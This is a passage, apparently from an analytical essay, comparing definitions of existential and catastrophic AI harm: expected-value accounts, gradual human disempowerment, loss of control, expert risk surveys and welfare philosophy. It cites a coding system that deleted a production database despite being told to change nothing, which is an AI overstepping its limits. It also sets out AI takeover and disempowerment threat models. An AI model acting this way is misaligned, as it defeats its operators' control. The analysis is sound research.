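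Greaves begins with the extinction of the human species. Humans will eventually die out, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Human extinction also need not be bad from an impartial point of view, since our descendants might evolve into another species, or intelligent and sentient beings of some other kind might replace us. Greaves therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. This still excludes a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers and a worldwide dictatorship that keeps almost everyone miserable for ever. Since these could be about as bad as extinction, she uses extinction as the standard for comparison and asks which other events come close to being as bad.

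One way to measure a lost future is to count the value that an event actually destroys. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the world. By this measure, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts forever but not if it collapses after 20 years, so nobody living through the first year can know whether it is one.

The same definition includes some innocent acts. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when she gets home, and so perhaps which children she later has. If one of her descendants founds a permanent dictatorship, the help "brought about" the loss of humanity's future. Greaves finds it only a little strange to call this an existential catastrophe, and notes that doing so would give no one a reason to stop helping people across roads. Counting only the harm within the event itself would exclude the road crossing, but it would also exclude extinction,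 because most of the loss from extinction comes in the centuries afterwards.

She prefers to count lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

E is the expected value of the future given the evidence available beforehand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, though she thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

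Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the expected future has a value of 100, and α is 50 per cent. Suppose also that a worldwide dictatorship is worth 2 if it lasts and 100 if people overthrow it. With a 1 per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is (0.99 × 2) + (0.01 × 100), or about 3. The takeover destroys 97 per cent of the future's expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later overthrow the dictatorship. With a 60 per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value is about 61, and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe.

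A further difficulty is that expected value depends on what people know. In a case that Greaves calls "secret lock-in", AI has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolution. When they learn the truth, the expected value they assign to the future falls sharply, so a definition based on such changes would count the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves thinks the catastrophe was the takeover. She proposes judging an event by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever had already happened. Discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so the discovery would not count as a catastrophe.

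An official judging an event afterwards would also have to use the probabilities from before it happened. Once everybody knows about a catastrophe, estimates of expected value already take it into account, so it no longer lowers them.

Greaves concludes that humanity's "potential" is a useful term only if it means the expected value of the future. If it means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow destroys none of it, because that future can still happen. Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can, but a lasting dictatorship is disastrous largely because people will not, or cannot, act that way.

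Her definition does not require permanence. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, though she would accept adding a requirement of permanence to keep attention on more realistic cases.

A harder problem is that some people doubt that early extinction would be so bad. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, might not accept extinction as a yardstick. They could still dread a permanent dictatorship but would need another way to measure how bad it would be.

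### Losing influence without an attack

A gradual loss of control is harder to date than a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without an attack, a plot among AI systems or a sudden leap in model capabilities. They mean the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, not individuals deferring too much to a chatbot.

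Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but even more because these institutions need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she works too. Even brutal regimes have depended on human labour, which gave people some influence and helped bring down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

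AI could remove that dependence through a series of ordinary business decisions. A company that keeps people in charge of every purchase and investment may lose to a rival that lets software decide. AI systems can work without rest, and companies can copy them cheaply, while human workers need years of training and their employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules. When people expect AI to take a job, fewer train for it, which makes replacement more likely.

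Losing one kind of influence makes it harder for people to resist losing others. People who lose their wages also lose most of their power as consumers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might try to protect human work by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on influencing the law and public opinion.

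Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme form of human disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, perhaps through shares or government payments, but most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen goals. If the loss is permanent, they count it as an existential catastrophe.

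One objection is that people can give work to machines without giving up control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep the right to overrule AI systems, replace them and rewrite their goals. Delegation permanently disempowers people only if they lose every realistic way to regain control, and anyone who argues that this will happen has to explain why. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to competition. That explanation is plausible for a single company, but less so for a large country that could tax or restrict all its companies together.

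Countries that live on oil revenue provide a partial test of whether governments neglect citizens they don't need to tax. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and is still one. This evidence is a reason to be less confident that representation would collapse along with income tax. But even an oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and there is no historical precedent for a state that has replaced them as well.

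Greaves's remarks about successors also suggest that an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the AI systems went on to create huge numbers of good lives. Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions by whether they satisfy what humans want, so they would count this outcome as a loss even though Greaves might not.

### Losing control of a model

In law and policy, "loss of control" usually means people losing control of an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions and found no agreement on how bad the loss must be or whether it can be temporary.

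The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) limits loss of control to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that breaks its operators' rules. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European wording but not under the *Safety Report*'s, because people could easily regain control.

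One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to stop. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic harm, a figure taken from a US government threshold for national emergencies and adjusted for inflation.

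To test the scheme, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate in dollars. They plotted the 12 by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they used the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph cannot show an event that is very severe but soon over. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives.

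They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. This is a large omission for anyone worried about Sidelining, which could happen while every AI system obeyed its operator. Competing companies' software might do exactly what each company wanted while people in general lost all say over the result.

### How much an AI system undoes

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal definition for a single AI agent. An agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still be useful, so the common comparison with the best result is a poor standard for catastrophe. The worst possible result is also a poor standard, because it is what a malicious agent would aim for. The usual fear, however, is of an agent that causes destruction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, as people harm animals when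 they cut down a rainforest.

Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value, B, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, O, is how well they would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want. Formally, O is the expected value of a sequence of states that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

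They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. A very short program could fill the game's world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Either would almost certainly erase the city, which is the kind of loss that O represents. Losing the city would still be better than the worst case, which for a player terrified of spiders might be a city of giant spiders.

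An agent's expected performance, V, is catastrophic to degree η if:

V ≤ B − η × (B − O)

If η is 0, any outcome no better than the baseline qualifies, even a robot knocking over a vase, whereas if η is 1, the outcome must be no better than a world unrelated to human wishes.

Marklund and colleagues calculate B and O for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with rewards near one square and penalties near another. People have already moved a marker fairly close to the first square and keep moving it closer. B is about 7.8 and O is 0. With η at 0.5, the limit is 3.9, so an agent with an expected score of 3 is catastrophic, while one with an expected score of 6 is harmful but not catastrophic.

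Of the 7.8 points, about 4.1 come from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements that people would make later. An agent that froze the marker where it started would lose 47 per cent of the difference between B and O. As with Bostrom's plateau, a permanent end to progress can therefore be very bad even if nothing gets worse.

The definition has some gaps. Marklund and colleagues do not choose a value of η for real decisions. Because η cannot exceed 1, a ruined world and a world of deliberate torture can both receive the highest degree. V also reflects the designer's preferences, so an agent designed by a dictator could score very well even if it helped him enslave everyone. The baseline removes only one agent. If thousands of companies deploy similar agents, removing any one may change almost nothing, so none would look catastrophic even if their combined effect was.

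### A family of endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, rather than putting existential catastrophes on a single scale. These can overlap, and none has to lead to another. They describe the state of the world with separate terms for biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and people's influence over its direction.

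Showing that humanity has reached one of these endpoints requires assessing its future prospects as well as its present state. Two wars might kill the same number of people, but only one might destroy the knowledge and organisation that survivors need to rebuild. Definitions also differ in how they treat a low chance of recovery. Greaves would count the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow as a catastrophe straight away, whereas for Sienicki and Sienicki it becomes permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

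The combined risk from separate endpoints depends on how much the dangers overlap. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three, its chance of avoiding all of them could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives 73 per cent, but that is right only if the dangers are independent, which is unlikely.

The classification shows what kind of loss a forecast is about, but not how bad that loss would be. Sienicki and Sienicki still count lost influence as existential only if it drastically reduces humanity's future potential, and judging whether it does requires something like Greaves's comparison of values.

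### Scoring the four test cases

Outbreak is far too small to count as a catastrophe under these definitions. It would take 500 such events to reach 10 million deaths, and the 20,000 lives lost in one are about two trillionths of the future lives in Bostrom's estimate. A real pathogen might also threaten civilisation, which would lower the expected value of the future much more, but the test case excludes that possibility.

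Outage causes $200 billion in losses, a fiftieth of the $10 trillion in the 2008 definition. That is enough to exceed Stix and colleagues' threshold for bounded loss of control, so Outage would qualify if people had lost control of the system. It is not an existential catastrophe, because engineers restore everything within a year.

Lost pay in Slump could reach $10 trillion if each of the 50 million workers lost $40,000 a year for 5 years, though employers' savings would offset much of this. Slump as described is not an existential catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues would probably still see it as an alarming step, because it removes the work that gives those people economic influence.

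Sidelining is the only one of the four that could be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as one, since it closely resembles a permanent form of relative disempowerment. It also fits Sienicki and Sienicki's description of permanent disempowerment. On Bostrom's chart its scope is pan-generational, but its severity is hard to place because nobody's quality of life falls.

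Whether Sidelining is a catastrophe under Greaves's definition depends on how much value it is judged to have. If extinction is worth 0 and humanity's expected future 100, Sidelining might be worth 90 because people go on living as well as before. It might be worth only 30 if people would otherwise have built a much better world, or if governing themselves has great value apart from how satisfied they are. With α at 50 per cent, Sidelining is a catastrophe only at the lower value.

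### Deciding before the future is known

The main weakness of these definitions is that nobody can observe permanence or lost future value when a decision is due. A regulator can count the dead after Outbreak, but to measure the harm of a takeover she would have to know how long it will last and what humanity would have done without it. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a failure to recover within 50 years does not prove that recovery is impossible, and after extinction nobody would be left to check.

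Defenders can reply that people act on expected value all the time. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell, the cave is unsafe to enter, even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent reduces existential risk, whether or not that regime would have lasted.

This reply is useful for someone choosing what to prevent, but less useful for someone applying a legal definition. In the earlier example, the dictatorship counted as an existential catastrophe if the chance of overthrow was 1 per cent, but not if it was 60 per cent. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much about a regime with no historical precedent.

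Bostrom accepts that such estimates rely on judgment and warns that the analysis itself may be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the study's figure. This is a reason for caution, but it also means nearly all of the final estimate comes from a guess about the study's reliability.

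Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Some signs would be visible early. For example, if workers' share of American income fell from 60 per cent to 30, statisticians would notice long before anyone could tell whether the change was permanent.

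## Scoring several kinds of harm side by side

Every metric described so far scores at least one of the four test cases at or near zero. One response is to give each kind of harm its own scale instead of looking for a single metric.

The philosophical basis for this is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and no common unit for measuring them. Isaiah Berlin defended it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), arguing that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict and that no single formula settles which should prevail. Joseph Raz proposed a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose you can't decide whether Outbreak or Sidelining is worse. If they were exactly equally bad, one more death in Outbreak would make it worse than Sidelining. Most people would still be undecided at 20,001 deaths, which suggests that the two harms are not equal but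 can't be compared precisely. A pluralist can still call both catastrophic, just as a hospital can admit a stroke patient and a burn patient without deciding who is worse off.

### How to build the scales

The list of harms in the survey of 272 experts came largely from a framework by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm from AI into tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they generally can't. Injuries, financial losses and property damage are tangible. Biased treatment, harmful content, and violations of privacy, civil rights or democratic norms are intangible.

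Their example of intangible harm is a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. Someone in the room could see the video and the child crying, but the harm could occur without tears, and nobody could verify it afterwards as they could a broken arm. One incident can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families' debts were tangible harm, and the disproportionate accusations against immigrants were intangible harm.

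Separating tangible from intangible harm keeps disputes about intangible harm from affecting the more reliable figures for tangible harm. But Hoffmann and Frase left the assessment of severity to a later version of their framework, so analysts can use it to identify a harm but not to judge how bad it is.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. For each risk, officials imagine a reasonable worst case and score several kinds of impact from 0 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. They consider the scope, scale and duration of the harm, mainly within Britain, and then combine the scores into one. The 2015 edition, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, had five kinds of impact: deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm, and psychological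 effects such as anxiety and outrage. The Cabinet Office has since expanded these to seven broad categories, according to its *Risk assessments*.

In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government rates both a national power outage and a pandemic as catastrophic. The guide mentions the "domino effect" an outage could have on water, communications and transport, which a count of direct deaths would largely miss.

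European Union law uses lists of harms without levels. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

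A single death meets the definition, so its threshold is far below what anyone would call a catastrophe. But a breach of rights can also meet it on its own, so legislators did not have to decide how many breaches are as bad as a death.

The Act's definition of "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for these models names four systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. None of the four is about rights as such, though manipulation comes close. The code also considers how fast a harm would spread, whether it would set off other harms and whether anyone could reverse it.

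### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

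For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show the chance that the harm would reach each level over the next five years. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

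The researchers described every level for ten areas of harm. These are the top two:

| Area | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property damage | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
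| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Environment | Widespread ecosystem collapse, extinction of species | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |
| Harmful content | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation | Civil wars, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |
| Differential treatment | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression worldwide |
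| Human and civil rights | Systematic violations affecting up to millions of people | Complete abolition of rights, or a rights catastrophe across continents |
| Democratic norms | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | A breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

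Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of causing catastrophic harm. Their average was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for the centralisation of power and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or states.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks, but every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more, and five stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous model capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12 per cent, while power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were at 11 per cent.

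The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were most at risk.

The researchers warn that these percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. People who specialise in AI risk may worry about it more than others do, and earlier studies found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do. Some results are also based on few people's ratings. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent.

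The 18 figures also don't show how likely a catastrophe is overall. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they were all parts of the same disaster. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because some of the risks cause others. For example, one expert described governance failure as a direct cause of unsafe deployment, and both could lead to the same attack.

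### Whether the levels match

The top level's rate of 100,000 dollars per death is less than a hundredth of the rate the US Department of Transportation uses. The rate also changes between levels. "Substantial" harm ends at 99 casualties or 100 million dollars, about 1 million dollars per casualty, while "severe" harm ends at a million deaths or 10 billion dollars, which is 10,000 dollars per death. In the privacy column, a leak of personal data on just over a million people counts as severe, the same level as an epidemic that kills 900,000, even though leaks of that size happen every year.

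Because the money limit is so low, a risk can reach the top level without killing anyone. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Comments on scams, cyberattacks and misinformation use $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. On this reading, ordinary fraud that continues year after year qualifies. According to one comment, AI-assisted scams had already passed the limit.

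The researchers first set the limit at 10 billion dollars, but they raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion dollars had no level to put it in.

Political harm may have the opposite problem. The researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. That would matter a great deal for comparing the results. Weapons and cyberattacks look slightly worse than power centralisation, with a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe against 18 per cent. Suppose the weapons figure represents disasters about as bad as a million deaths. Suppose also that a tenth of the power figure represents lock-in as bad as 100 million deaths, and the rest represents outcomes as bad as a million. The expected harm is then:

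Weapons and cyberattacks: 0.21 × 1 million = 210,000 deaths

Power centralisation: (0.018 × 100 million) + (0.162 × 1 million) = about 2 million deaths

Power centralisation is now more than nine times as bad. The experts gave each risk one set of probabilities covering all ten areas, so nobody can check whether a tenth is the right share. An expert who gave power centralisation a high rating might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship or of startups that lost their investors' money.

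The survey's main result is therefore best read as showing that experts think most of these risks are fairly likely to cause large harm of some kind. It doesn't show that they think 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing something as bad as a million deaths.

### The worst score or the total

The survey's summary of catastrophic harm joins deaths, dollars and intangible harm with the word "or". Reaching the top level in any one area is enough, which amounts to taking the worst score. The British method of 2015 took the average instead. If s₁ is the score in the first area, s₂ in the second, and so on, the two rules are:

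Worst score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Ranking disasters by their worst score can give the opposite order from ranking them by their total score. If the survey's levels are numbered from 1 to 5, a disaster that costs 150 billion dollars but does negligible harm of every other kind scores 5 in one area and 1 in the other nine. A second disaster that is severe in all ten areas, with 900,000 deaths, national infrastructure collapse and an authoritarian takeover, scores 4 in each. Judged by the worst score, only the first is catastrophic. The total is clearly the better guide here, at 14 for the first disaster and 40 for the second.

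Averaging understates harm that is concentrated in one category. Under the 2015 British method, an emergency that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would have averaged 1, however many people it killed.

Totals and averages also depend on how the list divides up harm. A factory fire might count twice, as property damage and as financial loss. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and child sexual exploitation to CSET's ten categories. A disaster that causes none of these three would have a lower average on the longer list. With the worst-score rule, adding categories can never lower a disaster's score, but it gives every disaster more chances to get the top score.

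Adding level numbers also treats every step as the same size. In the survey's column for physical harm, the step from level 1 to level 2 is from minor injuries to serious ones, while the step from 4 to 5 can be from a thousand deaths to more than a million. The survey's average severity scores have the same problem. Harm that is sure to be level 3 has an average of 3, and so does harm with an even chance of being level 1 or level 5. The first means at most 99 casualties, whereas the second could mean a 50 per cent chance of more than a million deaths. False information came fifth in average severity, at 3.44, barely below the 3.49 for dangerous model capabilities, but its chance of catastrophic harm was 12.8 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

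Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose using only the order of severity levels, because precise severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that people who classify AI incidents often rate the same incident differently. Their measure ranks kinds of harm by how concentrated the incidents are at particular severity levels. They note that a linear formula converts it into the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure based on average ranks, and vice versa. But averaging ranks treats the steps between levels as equal, so the proposal still relies on arbitrary scores.

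Analysts can avoid weights by calling one disaster worse than another only if it does at least as much harm in every area and more in at least one. This rule is hard to dispute, but it leaves most pairs of disasters unranked.

### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The experts struggled to adapt the scale's column on human and civil rights to this risk. One expert was almost certain that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might cause far more suffering than factory farming ever has. This view doesn't fit the scale well, because the top level covers all harm from 100 billion dollars up. Another expert also considered the danger that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare.

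The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and cautioned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. They still count it among the 24 risks they report as having at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so that list includes a risk whose ratings they advise readers not to rely on.

A separate column would be better, but someone would have to decide what belongs in it. Mistreating a million AI systems might be a moral disaster or no harm at all, depending on whether they can feel anything. The scale also leaves out animals, whose capacity to suffer is much less controversial.

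### An imperfect scale or none

The researchers defend their scale on the grounds that they needed a common one to compare such different risks. They had six experts think aloud while using it, then adjusted the levels in response. They accept that the levels don't match perfectly, and suggest that matching them would take a separate Delphi study.

Leaving intangible harms out of a scale gives them a weight of zero. For the loss of democracy, zero is probably further from the truth than any weight the researchers might have chosen. I think this is a good reason to include columns for intangible harms, but it doesn't justify reducing all ten columns to one level. The researchers could have asked for separate probabilities in each area and published them side by side, though the experts would then have had to give 20 sets of probabilities for every risk instead of two. An easier improvement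 would be to ask each expert which kind of harm they mainly had in mind.

### Scores for the four test cases

This table scores the test cases on the survey's scale. An area gets 1 point if the case includes no harm of that kind. The higher totals for Slump and Sidelining apply if their losses also count as violations of human rights.

| Test case | Worst score | Area with the worst score | Total out of 50 |
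|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 4 (severe) | Physical harm | 13 |
| Outage | 5 (catastrophic) | Financial loss | 14 |
| Slump | 5 (catastrophic) | Financial loss | 14 or 17 |
| Sidelining | 5 (catastrophic) | Democratic norms | 14 or 18 |

Outbreak ranks last under both rules, although it is the only case in which anyone dies. Its 20,000 deaths are one-fiftieth of the number needed for the top level, while Outage's losses are twice the amount needed. That level is described as "economic collapse", which hardly fits losses that people recover from within a year, but its dollar threshold is clear.

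Slump reaches the top level for money if each of its 50 million workers loses at least 2,000 dollars in total and employers' savings are not subtracted from the loss, as in the expert's example of the software engineers. If losing housing and medical care counts as a rights violation, Slump is worse than Outage without weights, because it scores as high for money and higher for rights. No other pair can be ranked without weights. Slump would not appear in MIT's tracker, which rates individual incidents and so leaves out losses that build up across many events.

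Sidelining fits the description of authoritarian lock-in, or something very like it. The main advantage of scoring several kinds of harm side by side is that it captures this case, which measures based on deaths, dollars or WELLBYs miss. But if lock-in should be ranked with 100 million deaths, the scale still badly understates it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident gives different results. Outbreak qualifies immediately. Outage does not count as an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, because engineers restore everything, but it could count as serious harm to property. Slump might qualify if people's health suffered badly without medical care, though it would be hard to identify the incident that caused the harm. Sidelining qualifies only if someone breaks a law that protects fundamental rights, and a government no longer accountable to its people could repeal that law first.

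## Can people who say they are content have suffered a catastrophe?

Sidelining scores zero in WELLBYs but scores highest of the four test cases on lost human capability. Which result is right depends on whether people can lose something important without ever feeling or reporting a loss. There are two well-known arguments that they can, one about people who get used to having less and the other about a machine that supplies pleasant illusions.

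### Getting used to less

Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum all criticised utilitarianism for ignoring adaptive preferences, which are desires that people have adjusted to fit their limited options. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People often stop wanting what they cannot have.
2. Someone who has stopped wanting a thing can be satisfied without it, although her circumstances are no better.
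3. If she is satisfied only because she had no alternative, her satisfaction doesn't show that she has lost nothing.
4. A measure based only on satisfaction can therefore miss a serious loss.

Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's desires sees no harm in keeping the grapes from him, even though the fox dislikes them only because he can't have them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this change happened unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Sen and Nussbaum worried more about self-abnegation, in which people deprived for a long time learn to ask for little, according to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*.

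Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In Singur, near Calcutta, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The widows may have got used to poor health, or they may have known they were unwell but thought it improper to complain to a stranger. In the second case, their answers didn't reflect how they saw their own health, and the argument about adaptation doesn't apply.

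Nussbaum gives a clearer case in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). She met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government campaign reached them, and then they became angry and demanded better. If their life satisfaction fell, the campaign would count as a harm in WELLBYs until the water arrived.

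People don't adapt to everything. The British evidence suggests that they don't get used to unemployment, so adaptation would probably not hide much of the harm in Slump. How far people would adapt to losing their political influence is unknown.

The third step is the most disputed, because adapting can be sensible. A man who gives up hope of becoming an Olympic sprinter and takes up gardening has not suffered a disaster. Someone who turns down university might have talked herself out of wanting it or might prefer to work, and she could give an interviewer the same answer either way. Elster would ask whether an obstacle changed her desires without her noticing, while Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether she has reason to value what she gave up.

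These tests give different results for Sidelining. People who once had influence might, like the fox, persuade themselves that they never cared for it. Elster's explanation would not cover their grandchildren, who would never have had influence or wanted it. Sen and Nussbaum's would, because the grandchildren would have grown up expecting little. Since the loss is permanent, most of the people who live with it would, like the grandchildren, never have had influence.

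### The experience machine

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and refined it in 1989. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You could write a great poem or bring about world peace, and it would feel real because you would not remember plugging in. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If a life is only as good as it feels, you should plug in.

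Most people say they wouldn't plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent refused in a study by Dan Weijers and 71 per cent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Philosophers traditionally concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself, since that would explain why so many people want it.

Later experiments weakened this conclusion. About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down. People may also prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard told students that they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. The encyclopedia's figure of 13 per cent choosing reality comes from a group who were told that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison. Students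 who were told nothing about their real lives split almost evenly between staying and leaving.

Weijers then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Support for reality was about 40 points lower than in Nozick's version, but only 12 of those points came from the stranger's history. Another 12 came from choosing for somebody else, and 16 from removing distracting details. Basil Smith suggests, more sympathetically, that people may prefer their present lives because they reasonably want to keep the relationships they have, and *Experience machine experiments* set out to investigate this.

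The machine also takes away much more than Sidelining does. Sidelined people still have real friends and homes, and any poems they write are their own. Refusing the machine is at most evidence that something besides feelings matters. That other thing may not be influence over the economy and government.

Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman is a closer match. The businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. His life feels exactly like that of a man who is loved and respected, yet it seems worse. Sidelined people who kept voting without knowing that their votes no longer changed anything would be in much the same position.

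Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) tested a similar comparison between two equally pleasant lives. More than 90 per cent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real one, but they had no option to say that the lives were equally good. Anyone with the slightest doubt that feelings are all that matters would pick the real life, because it is just as pleasant.

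Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort such answers, since only the real life does any good for others. People might likewise object to Sidelining because taking away someone's say is unjust, without thinking she is worse off. If so, a definition based on rights could count the injustice, but one based on welfare could not.

### What defenders of welfare can reply

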